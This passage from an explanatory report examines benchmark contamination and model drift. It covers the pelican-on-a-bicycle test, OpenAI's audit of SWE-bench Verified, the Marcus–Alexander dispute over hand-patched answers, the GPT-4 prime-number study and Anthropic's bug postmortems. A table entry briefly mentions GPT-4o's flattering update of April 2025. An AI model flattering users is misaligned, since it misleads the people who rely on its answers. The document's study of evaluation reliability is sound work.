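Larger tests found the same pattern. *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven leading models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the altered ones, often because they confidently repeated the old solution. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) used elementary school problems and found that changing one phrase could lower the scores of top models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, by as much as 60%.

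These tests are a little unfair, because someone who receives a slightly altered version of a familiar riddle may reasonably assume the sender made a mistake. People also answer from memory. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although it was Noah's ark.

The models in these studies are also from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would repeat an old solution. In 2026, the best models tested on Li and colleagues' minimal pairs kept applying a removed requirement only somewhat more often than people did.

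An altered riddle also loses its value as a test. Once people have shared the version with the male surgeon widely enough, developers will collect it with their other training data, and a model can learn its answer.

### The pelican on a bicycle

Since October 2024, Simon Willison has asked new models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is an image format that describes shapes with text commands, so a language model can draw by writing code. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) explained that he was fairly sure no such drawings were in training data yet.

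Willison then published the results for model after model, and the test became famous. In September 2026 he spotted a pelican on a bicycle in OpenAI's video introducing GPT-6 Astra to developers. His collection would be poor training material, however, because many of the drawings are bad. In April he recommended a repository by Steve Cosman that deliberately makes this problem worse; the first image it labels as a pelican riding a bicycle shows a bear on a snowboard.

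Readers often asked Willison how he knew that AI companies weren't training for his test. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replied that they would get caught. If a model ever drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse drawings would show that the company had trained for the test. He added that even the best pelicans were still laughably bad, and quoted a denial from OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin: "we do not hill climb on svg art".

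Willison carried out this plan only in occasional spot checks. Castillo (2026) did it systematically in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, combining eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts. He gave each prompt to seven models from different companies three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each drawing from 1 to 5.

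The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. These rankings could mean only that pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw, so Castillo also estimated how much better each company did on them than the subject's difficulty and the company's other drawings would predict. No company had a significant advantage on pelicans or on the exact combination. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had a significant advantage on bicycles, but with 21 such tests we would expect about one false positive.

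Castillo also looked for signs of a memorized picture. The pelican faced right in all 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle, and no other combination faced right every time. But 60% of all the drawings faced right, including 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters. OtherShrezzing, a Hacker News user, had suggested that a data company might be selling well-drawn animals on vehicles as training material. Willison replied that somebody would probably have told him if that were happening.

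The study could easily have missed a small effect, because the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Castillo compared each company with the average of the seven, so if all of them had trained on the pelican equally, his method would have treated it as an easy subject. In that case, though, we would expect the pelican to rank higher than 42nd. He also didn't test the companies' strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

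As Castillo says, the method can't detect whether a company trained its model on SVG drawing in general, because the model's drawings of every subject would improve together. Google may have done this. Willison (2026), in *pelican-riding-a-bicycle*, said in October that Google was the only lab he knew of whose staff had invested in SVG specifically. Such training would really improve the model's drawing, but it would still distort a test that people use as a rough guide to a model's overall quality.

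Willison has now stopped using the pelican test to judge how good a model is. In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, Willison (2026) wrote in July that the drawings had matched the quality of the models surprisingly well for the first year, but that the connection was "mostly severed". GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, but he didn't think it was as good a model as Fable. The test also doesn't measure how reliably a model uses tools over a long conversation, which he considers most important. He remained unconvinced that companies were training for the test.

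Willison still finds the pelican test useful for comparing versions from the same company. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (2026), he reported that GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning level drew a better pelican than GPT-5.6 Sol at any level.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination also affects serious benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code as it was before the repair, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks, and companies then routinely reported their scores on it.

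The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, examined whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution and so rejected other correct ones. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

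The 59.4% applies only to these hard cases and comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The other 362 tasks, which OpenAI didn't audit, may have flaws too. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached.

OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details they were unlikely to have guessed. GPT-5.2 gave the exact code of one repair after a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and gave the four lines of code below it. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the repair, including the line numbers.

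OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks this worked for, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how common it is. The models may have learned the repairs without seeing the benchmark itself. The repairs are part of popular projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites, and AI developers train on that code because it is good.

Memorization and flawed tests make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The test for one of them required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1. A programmer who worked only from the description could write a good repair and still fail, so the test rewarded memory over skill.

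OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination. Over eight months, the best score on the new benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. SWE-Bench Pro was not a good test despite its low contamination, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

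### How testers look for contamination

Outsiders can't search the training data of ChatGPT or Claude, so they have to infer contamination from the models' answers. Each of the three common methods can miss it.

Testers can ask a model to complete a question or its solution word for word, as OpenAI did. An exact match on something long and unusual is strong evidence of exposure, provided the tester hasn't given the answer away. OpenAI had to guard against this because GPT-5 was given the solutions during the questioning. A failure to recite is only weak evidence that the model wasn't exposed, because it may remember the answer without the wording or refuse to reproduce text. Even a perfect recitation doesn't show that exposure raised the score. The method is nearly useless for viral questions, since a recent model may well know the strawberry joke whether or not it can count.

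Some benchmark makers add a canary string, a unique run of characters that developers can use to keep the benchmark's files out of their training data. This works only if developers filter for the string, and the filter misses questions that people retype in posts without it.

Another method is to compare a model's results on questions published before and after its training cutoff. In March 2023 the engineer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, then found that the drop came in September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. A drop that sharp is hard to explain unless the older problems were in the training data, but a smaller one might only mean that the newer questions were harder. The published cutoff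 can also mislead, because developers may add later material in post-training.

A single viral question has only one publication date, so testers can't run this comparison within one model. If they compare two models instead, the newer one may do better just because it is a better model. They can, however, give more weight to the earliest results, because any model trained later could have learned the answer from the viral posts. For example, the five models that passed Opper's car wash test every time were on sale within days of the question's first appearance, so they had almost certainly not learned the answer that way.

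The third method is to compare the model's answers to the original question with its answers to altered versions, as Castillo did. This is the most practical method for viral questions because it needs no information from the developer. But it can give a false alarm if the altered versions are harder, or if the model's skill is unreliable, as it may be with "cranberry". It can also miss contamination if the developer has trained on many variants, or if people have already posted the tester's variants online.

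Altered versions work best when the famous answer is wrong for them. If a model sends the farmer back across the river when the boat has room for everyone, the old riddle is the obvious source of its answer. If a tester only replaces the pelican with a heron, a bad drawing isn't similar evidence of memorization, because herons may simply be hard to draw.

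## Were critics' counterexamples fixed by hand?

For years before the Tower of Hanoi dispute, Gary Marcus had been publishing easy questions that language models got wrong, many of them with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Later models answered most of those questions correctly. Some people concluded that the models had only needed time to improve, while others suspected that OpenAI had quietly supplied the answers.

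### The lists and the reruns

Marcus's first well-known list appeared in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. GPT-2 was an early OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received. It could finish a sentence about growing up in Rome with "Italian", but named the wrong language for four of five less prominent places. Marcus concluded that such systems had no real sense of time, place or causality, and that researchers should consider investing in different approaches.

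GPT-3, roughly a hundred times larger, came out a few months later. OpenAI didn't give Marcus and Davis access, so the researcher Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts for them. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Marcus and Davis argued that the new model still had no idea what it was talking about. Their full record, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), lists 157 tests with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts the game handled well and didn't count how many.

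In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on prompts from the lists in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He used nine that GPT-2 had failed and six that GPT-3 had failed.

| Prompt, abridged | Answer in 2020 | Alexander's result in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies are on a table and I add another. The total is... | "five trophies" (GPT-2) | "three" |
| I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent... | "Creole" (GPT-2) | "Greek" |
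| I left my keys in a pub and went home. My keys are now... | on an "old genie" in a tower in England (GPT-2) | "in my purse" |
| You accidentally pour a little grape juice into your cranberry juice, and drink it. | "You are now dead." (GPT-3) | You take a sip to see if it ruins the taste |
| The dining table is wider than the doorway, so you will have to... | saw the door in half (GPT-3) | remove the table's legs |

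Alexander gave the newer model between five and seven out of nine on the first list, depending on how strict he was, and 4.5 out of six on the second. He also tried a similar example for each question to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's own examples by hand, and reported that it hadn't. But he didn't print the similar examples, so nobody else can judge how much they differed from Marcus's.

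Some of the improvement predated the new model, because the old GPT-3 could already get at least two of Alexander's six prompts right some of the time. Marcus and Davis had run most of their 2020 prompts at two settings, one of which allowed more randomness. GPT-3's answer to the table prompt was to saw the door in half at one setting and to take the table apart at the other. They marked the second answer as a success. The prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette also passed at one setting and failed at the other.

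Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected more broadly that Alexander, by retesting only past failures, could detect improvement but never decline. They reran 80 of the prompts on the newer model and found that successes had risen from 45% to 50% and failures had fallen from 45% to 40%. With so few prompts, a change that small could easily be chance. Some answers had got worse. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, there are seven, but in 2022 it answered five. Davis and Marcus agreed that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and that its mistakes were subtler, which a strict pass-or-fail score does not show.

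After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's blog gave it all 15 prompts and reported that it got every one right. One online commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had included the questions in the training data, because everyone there knew Marcus had used them to break GPT-3. Another doubted that collecting web pages alone would have helped much, since posts about the failures print the wrong answers. That is mostly true, but the 2020 record also includes some right answers, such as solving the table problem by tipping the table on its side or taking off its legs. The reader tried a couple of the questions in altered form and GPT-4 did just as well, which is encouraging, but two or so questions are far too few to rule out a patch.

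### Did contractors rewrite GPT-3's answers?

Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, made the most specific accusation of hand-patching. In January 2022 he asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed and got four contradictory answers. When he asked again on 18 March, he got the same sensible warning twice. He had just read in OpenAI's documentation that about 40 contractors had labeled data for the model. In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022), he concluded that the contractors had probably "hand-coded good answers" to publicized questions.

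Smith then tried to test this by finding new questions that GPT-3 answered badly and telling one of his sons that the labelers would soon fix them. The next day, most of the answers were better. On 18 March, GPT-3 had responded that there was no definitive answer to whether he should start a campfire with a match or a bat, and on 19 March it recommended the match. When he asked about a box or a match instead, its answer was noncommittal again. Smith took this as confirmation that somebody had corrected only the answer to the original question.

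The statistician Andrew Gelman repeated the accusation in a blog post, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), and commenters disputed it. One was a former OpenAI employee who had helped write the GPT-3 paper. Another noted that OpenAI's public test page, the Playground, could display the probability of each token in an answer, which OpenAI would have had to fake if people were writing the answers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Katyanna Quach, a reporter for The Register, that "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith wrote, "I was mistaken." Gelman changed his headline and added a correction.

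Two commenters who reran the questions offered a better explanation, that Smith had unknowingly used two different models. Their answers from text-davinci-001 matched his from 18 March, and their answers from its successor, text-davinci-002, matched his from 19 March. The older model hedged more. So Smith's prediction came true, but it would also have come true if the Playground had switched him to a newer model overnight.

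The explanation doesn't account for what happened on 28 March, when Smith again asked whether he should use random numbers to grade his students and GPT-3 went back to hedging, in new words. But a handwritten correction explains this even less well, because OpenAI would have had no reason to withdraw a good answer nine days later.

The responses to the table prompt are also evidence against stored answers. In March, Smith's version of GPT-3 suggested serving dinner in the dining room. In June, Alexander's suggested taking the legs off the table, while the one Davis and Marcus tested suggested turning the table sideways. If a contractor had written one correct answer for the system to return, all three tests should have produced it.

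OpenAI did use human-written answers, but in training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how the company made InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that Smith had read about. It hired about 40 contractors on the basis of a screening test, and the work had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This set had about 13,000 training prompts.
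2. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings.
3. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to make InstructGPT produce answers that the second model scored highly. The 31,000 prompts in this step had no human answers or rankings.

Most of the prompts came from people using the Playground, who saw a recurring notice that OpenAI could train on what they typed. Smith was therefore partly right, because a critic who typed a trick question there might have been submitting it for training, and a contractor might then have written the correct answer. But OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and nearly half of the users' prompts asked the model to generate text such as stories. Ouyang and colleagues don't mention collecting publicized failures, and they report that InstructGPT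 "still makes simple mistakes".

The best evidence for a narrow patch comes from a 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human*. One commenter asked text-davinci-002 many times whether grape juice tastes better with sour milk, and got exactly Smith's answer each time, even at the maximum randomness setting. The model gave a similar "no" for sour cream, but it hedged when the commenter asked about sour cream in wine or reworded the original question. The commenter concluded that people had supplied some of the answers directly.

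However, text-davinci-002 often repeated its answers, and Davis and Marcus found it much less variable in their rerun than the 2020 model. One of their prompts describes a lawyer whose suit is stained and who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. They and Alexander received answers that began with almost the same 15 words. Both answers went along with wearing the bathing suit, which no contractor would have written as a correction. An identical answer on every attempt is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it.

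So OpenAI did train GPT-3 on contractors' answers, including answers to prompts that users had typed. There is no good evidence that contractors edited answers as people asked questions, and OpenAI denied it. Nobody has shown that the company wrote training examples for Marcus and Davis's questions either, but outsiders can't rule this out because OpenAI keeps its training data secret. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his reply to Alexander, Marcus said only that this might have happened "for all we know".

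People also disagreed about whether such training would be cheating. One LessWrong commenter compared GPT-3 to a child who answers a question wrongly, hears the right answer from a parent, and gets it right the next day. The commenter argued that we wouldn't say the parent was secretly answering. Another replied that asking the same question again can't show whether the child understood.

### The argument from the trend

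Alexander's argument in *My Bet* doesn't depend on any single question. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Marcus presented a list of easy questions that GPT-2 failed as evidence that its whole approach was failing.
2. Later models that used the same approach on a larger scale answered most of them.
3. If a failure disappears when the model gets bigger, it wasn't caused by a missing ingredient that size can't supply.
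4. The same thing happened to the GPT-3 list.
5. So the failures of today's models will probably disappear too, and aren't good evidence of a permanent limit.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because the newer GPT-3 benefited greatly from human feedback training, not just from its size. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Their comparison measured what people like in ordinary use, not success on trick questions, but it still makes the gains hard to attribute to size.

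The same thing happened in early 2025, when Marcus listed mistakes he had found in the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o. For example, when asked for a table of every US state, it had left some out. One of his critics gave the same requests to o1, which was already on sale, and found none of those mistakes. OpenAI had built o1 by training it to reason at length. These cases support the claim that the failures weren't permanent, but not the title of Alexander's post, "AI Size Solves Flubs".

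The trend also can't show that the models are approaching human intelligence, and Alexander doesn't claim that it does. His example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that would greet a user again if the user typed "Hello" mid-conversation. A programmer could easily fix that, and ELIZA would still be unintelligent. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same point about the GPT models in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters ...*. He doubted that each new model would avoid the last one's blunders, but said that even if it did, this wouldn't show that the models were approaching artificial general intelligence.

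### The argument from endless failures

Marcus and Davis sort the failures into kinds, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning, and keeping track of objects and people. Marcus replied to Alexander with an argument about these kinds:

1. Whenever a new model comes out, people quickly find more simple questions of the same kinds that it fails.
2. A system with a working model of the physical and social world wouldn't keep failing such questions.
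3. So the newer models answer more of the questions correctly without having acquired such a model.

Later evidence has supported the first step. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Marcus and Davis wrote in *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things* that it was making the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors. In 2026, most of the models that Opper tested got the car wash question wrong.

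But a steady supply of failures doesn't show how often a model fails. Critics can try as many questions as they like and publish the ones that work, and Marcus and Davis admitted in 2020 that they had discarded an unknown number of successes. A chatbot that got only one in 10,000 questions wrong would still give critics 100,000 mistakes to choose from after a billion answers. People keep making mistakes too. More than a quarter of those who answered Opper's poll would have walked to the car wash.

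Alexander used a similar objection against the second step. In a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, he reported giving a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT. She got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. The comparison is weak evidence for either side, because he tested one child and the questions were ones that earlier models had failed. But few people would say that a five-year-old has no model of the world. Alexander thinks people also start by matching patterns and slowly build up to logical reasoning, though he put his confidence in this at close to 50%.

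Marcus's main practical complaint, that these systems aren't stable or trustworthy, is still valid despite the objection. A user who can't predict which simple question a system will get wrong has to check every answer, and that is a good reason for caution whether or not the cause is a missing world model.

The two arguments' conclusions are compatible, because every published failure might disappear within two years while people go on finding new ones. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures if they had a day with GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. They disagree about whether AI needs some new ingredient, such as the hand-built symbolic reasoning that Marcus favors, for such failures to become as rare as they are in people.

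### New questions, failure rates and forecasts

Alexander was right to try unpublished questions, but his check would have been stronger evidence if he had recorded how many he tried and published them afterwards, as Li and colleagues did with their minimal pairs. The best models matched people on those pairs but struggled with Wu and colleagues' impossible requests, so a good result on one kind of everyday reasoning may not extend to another.

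Failure rates are the fairest way to compare models over time, but nobody has a good series of them going back to 2020. Marcus and Davis explicitly discouraged researchers from using their prompts to measure progress, and because the prompts are public, a high score on them today would mean little. A proper series would need new questions for each generation of models, written in the same way each time, along with a count of the questions discarded and people's scores on the same questions. Without that, we can't tell how much of the improvement since GPT-3 comes from models failing less often and how much from critics having to look harder.

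In his reply, Marcus guessed that breaking GPT-4 might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one. He overestimated the length needed, because most models still failed the car wash question, which is three short sentences long, about three years after GPT-4 came out. He correctly predicted that GPT-4 would make many mistakes, but this doesn't settle the argument because Alexander had predicted the same.

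Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that within three years, image generators would be able to follow detailed descriptions that confused OpenAI's DALL-E 2. He claimed victory after only three months, but retracted the claim when readers pointed out errors in the pictures. In 2025 he claimed victory again with much better evidence, using images from ChatGPT. Because he had committed to his prediction in advance, this result supports his view much more strongly than the reruns did. However, the descriptions had been public since 2022, so a developer could have trained on them, and the bet didn't test the reasoning that he and Marcus were arguing about.

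In his follow-up post, Alexander also made five forecasts about language models. The first two have a deadline of 2030.

| Forecast | His probability | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model will be significantly better than those of 2022, and Marcus will admit it | 97% | Very nearly settled in his favor |
| A language model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Open |
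| The first widely accepted AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| It will do so without a shift to the kind of hand-added symbolic systems that Marcus favors | 66% | Open |
| It will need almost no new ideas at all | 40% | Open |

Marcus wrote in 2023 that there could be "zero doubt" that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3, though he didn't say by how much.

Alexander suggested judging the second by whether a model could beat a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's. The best models might well pass that test now. But in April 2026, ChatGPT told a TechRadar reporter to walk to the car wash, an answer most people would call embarrassing.

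The last three can't be settled until most people agree that something is AGI, and even then the fourth could be hard to judge. In his 2022 reply, Marcus exempted language models combined with symbolic systems, such as AI21's Jurassic-X. ChatGPT and Claude now pass calculations to Python, an ordinary symbolic program. If an AGI works that way, Marcus could say that it needed the symbolic component he had recommended, and Alexander could say that the model had simply learned to use a tool.

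## How do unannounced updates make capability claims expire?

Gary Smith suspected that people were rewriting GPT-3's answers, but OpenAI had probably switched him to a newer model overnight. Anyone who tests a chatbot by its product name could be misled in the same way. "ChatGPT can't do this" describes whatever OpenAI was running under that name on the day of the test, and the company can replace it the next day without changing the name.

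Testers who use a programming interface can protect themselves from some changes, but not all, by naming a snapshot. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, which they can call again later. An alias is an undated name, such as gpt-5-mini, which the developer points at one snapshot and can later point at a newer one.

| What can change | Example | Does naming a snapshot in the API help? |
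|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training sets | GPT-4o's flattering update in April 2025 | Yes |
| System prompt | The revisions to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt | Yes, since the app's prompt doesn't apply there |
| Router | The one in ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched | Yes, since the tester picks the model |
| Default reasoning effort | Claude Code in March and April 2026 | Only if the tester also sets the effort |
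| Serving software, which runs the model on the company's computers | Claude's bugs in August and September 2025 | No |

### How long a snapshot lasts

Developers eventually shut down snapshots, because keeping old models running takes up computing capacity. OpenAI sorts its models into active, deprecated and shut down. A deprecated model still works but has an announced shutdown date, and OpenAI emails the customers affected. In a 2026 email, which a user posted on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gave a set of older models another three to six months. The first GPT-5 snapshot, dated 7 August 2025, is due to shut down on 10 December 2026, 16 months later.

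A customer asked on the same forum, in *Clarification needed*, whether the undated name gpt-5-mini would disappear along with the dated one. An undated name, or alias, can keep a customer's software working, but the model behind it may change, while a dated snapshot stays the same until it stops working.

Recommended replacements go out of date too. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the image model gpt-image-1-mini in December, and its *Deprecations* page recommended gpt-image-2 instead. The company changed the recommendation to two versions of gpt-image-2.6 before it shut down the old model.

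Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. It also lists the earliest possible retirement dates for its current models, some as late as September 2027. The company acknowledges that retirements take away models that researchers need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to offer past models again one day.

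Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit of published studies is discussed below, put the typical time from submission to publication at about 180 days, three times the sixty-day minimum notice for retiring a model. If a developer gave only that minimum notice just after researchers submitted a paper on a model, the paper would typically appear about four months after the model was retired.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

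*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) made people take this problem seriously. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on tasks that included math, sensitive questions, writing code and a medical exam. The researchers sent the same prompts to both versions through the API, with randomness set low. They could do this only because OpenAI was still running both snapshots in the API, while people using ChatGPT itself could not choose between them.

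For the result that made the news, the researchers asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June.

All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller whole numbers. They reported in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They called all four versions "equally awful" and suggested that fine-tuning might have shown one version more primes and another more composites. On this account, GPT-4 never had the skill it seemed to lose, and only its default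 guess had changed.

In response, Chen and colleagues revised the paper on 1 August, adding 500 composite numbers, which meant guessing would now score about 50%. They also asked each question with and without an instruction to think step by step.

| Prompt | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 59.6% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |

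Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the June version of GPT-4, which called about 99% of the numbers composite. But the March version could do better than guess, because always answering "prime" wouldn't have scored 84%. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have got about 70% of the composites. Chen and colleagues read eight of its step-by-step answers and found the reasoning mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. The two teams got different results for March, perhaps because they used different composites or wording.

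The biggest change was in whether GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning. Its step-by-step answers averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June, the length of "[No]". The researchers found the same thing in a second task, counting "happy" numbers. A number is happy if you reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, as 13 does (1 + 9 = 10, then 1 + 0 = 1). GPT-4's accuracy with the step-by-step instruction fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without the instruction, it was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so the newer version was no worse when both answered directly.

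A model's behavior is what it does with a particular prompt, while its capability is what it can do with the best prompt anyone can find. Behavior can therefore drift without any loss of capability. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence GPT-4's capability had declined, and that it now needed slightly different prompts. That is a fair reading, but Chen and colleagues didn't search for better prompts for the June version, so we can't rule out a loss.

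The distinction doesn't help a customer whose software sends the same prompt every day. In June, GPT-4 started adding formatting marks around its code even when told to write only code, so the output often failed to run as written. The model had still got better at programming. A reader of the essay noted that its success rate had risen from 50% to 70% once the researchers removed the marks.

The swing on primes was also unusually large. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier project, ChatLog, which monitored ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly shifts of under 5%. They say their own aim was to show that large drift can happen on simple tasks, not to measure how ChatGPT had changed overall.

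### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

A model's answers can also get worse while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software that runs Claude.

The first bug began on 5 August 2025 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it far more common. It peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on 31 August. Someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people could get bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

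On 25 August Anthropic introduced an error that occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The same day it deployed new code for choosing the next token, which exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that prepares code to run on a chip. The fault sometimes excluded the most probable token. Whether it occurred depended on unrelated conditions, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

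The effects also depended on where a customer bought access. At its peak, the misrouting affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, while on Google's it always affected less than 0.0004%. Two researchers could therefore have tested the same model on the same day through different sellers and got different results without either making a mistake.

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and its own tests didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. According to the company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first bug began.

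Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check this claim, but a bug is a better explanation for stray Thai characters than an attempt to save money.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The next episode affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three separate changes.

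On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. It announced the change in the product and let people switch back, but most kept the default. After complaints, it reversed the change on 7 April. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with default settings in late February, late March and late April would therefore have tested it at high, medium and high effort, though the model's name and weights were the same each time.

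On 26 March Anthropic tried to save computing time by deleting Claude's old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. But a bug deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but became repetitive and increasingly forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Opus 4.7 later found it when Anthropic gave the model the faulty code to review with enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

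The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so when Anthropic released it on 16 April, the company told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Anthropic then ran a wider set of tests while deleting the prompt's lines one at a time, a kind of comparison Jo never made with "Lead with specifics". One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line in place, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

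A 3% drop on one test is small, and the instruction was in use for only four days, so it can't explain complaints that had started in early March. It is still a useful example, because Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks and missed the effect. The company now says it will run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

In an April blog post, Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were well founded, but that the harness had caused the problems, not the models. A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API that month and reported no decline would also have been correct.

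### How old are the models in published studies?

Even a model that never changes goes out of date while researchers write up their results. For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 medical papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. For each paper that named a model, they measured the time from the release of the newest model named to the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months at the start of 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. It would have risen to nearly 33 months if researchers had kept to the same mix of model families.

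Randomized trials are the strongest form of medical evidence, but they tested some of the oldest models. The median trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review. OpenAI will have offered its first GPT-5 snapshot for a total of 16 months, so by the time a typical trial comes out, doctors may no longer be able to use the model it tested.

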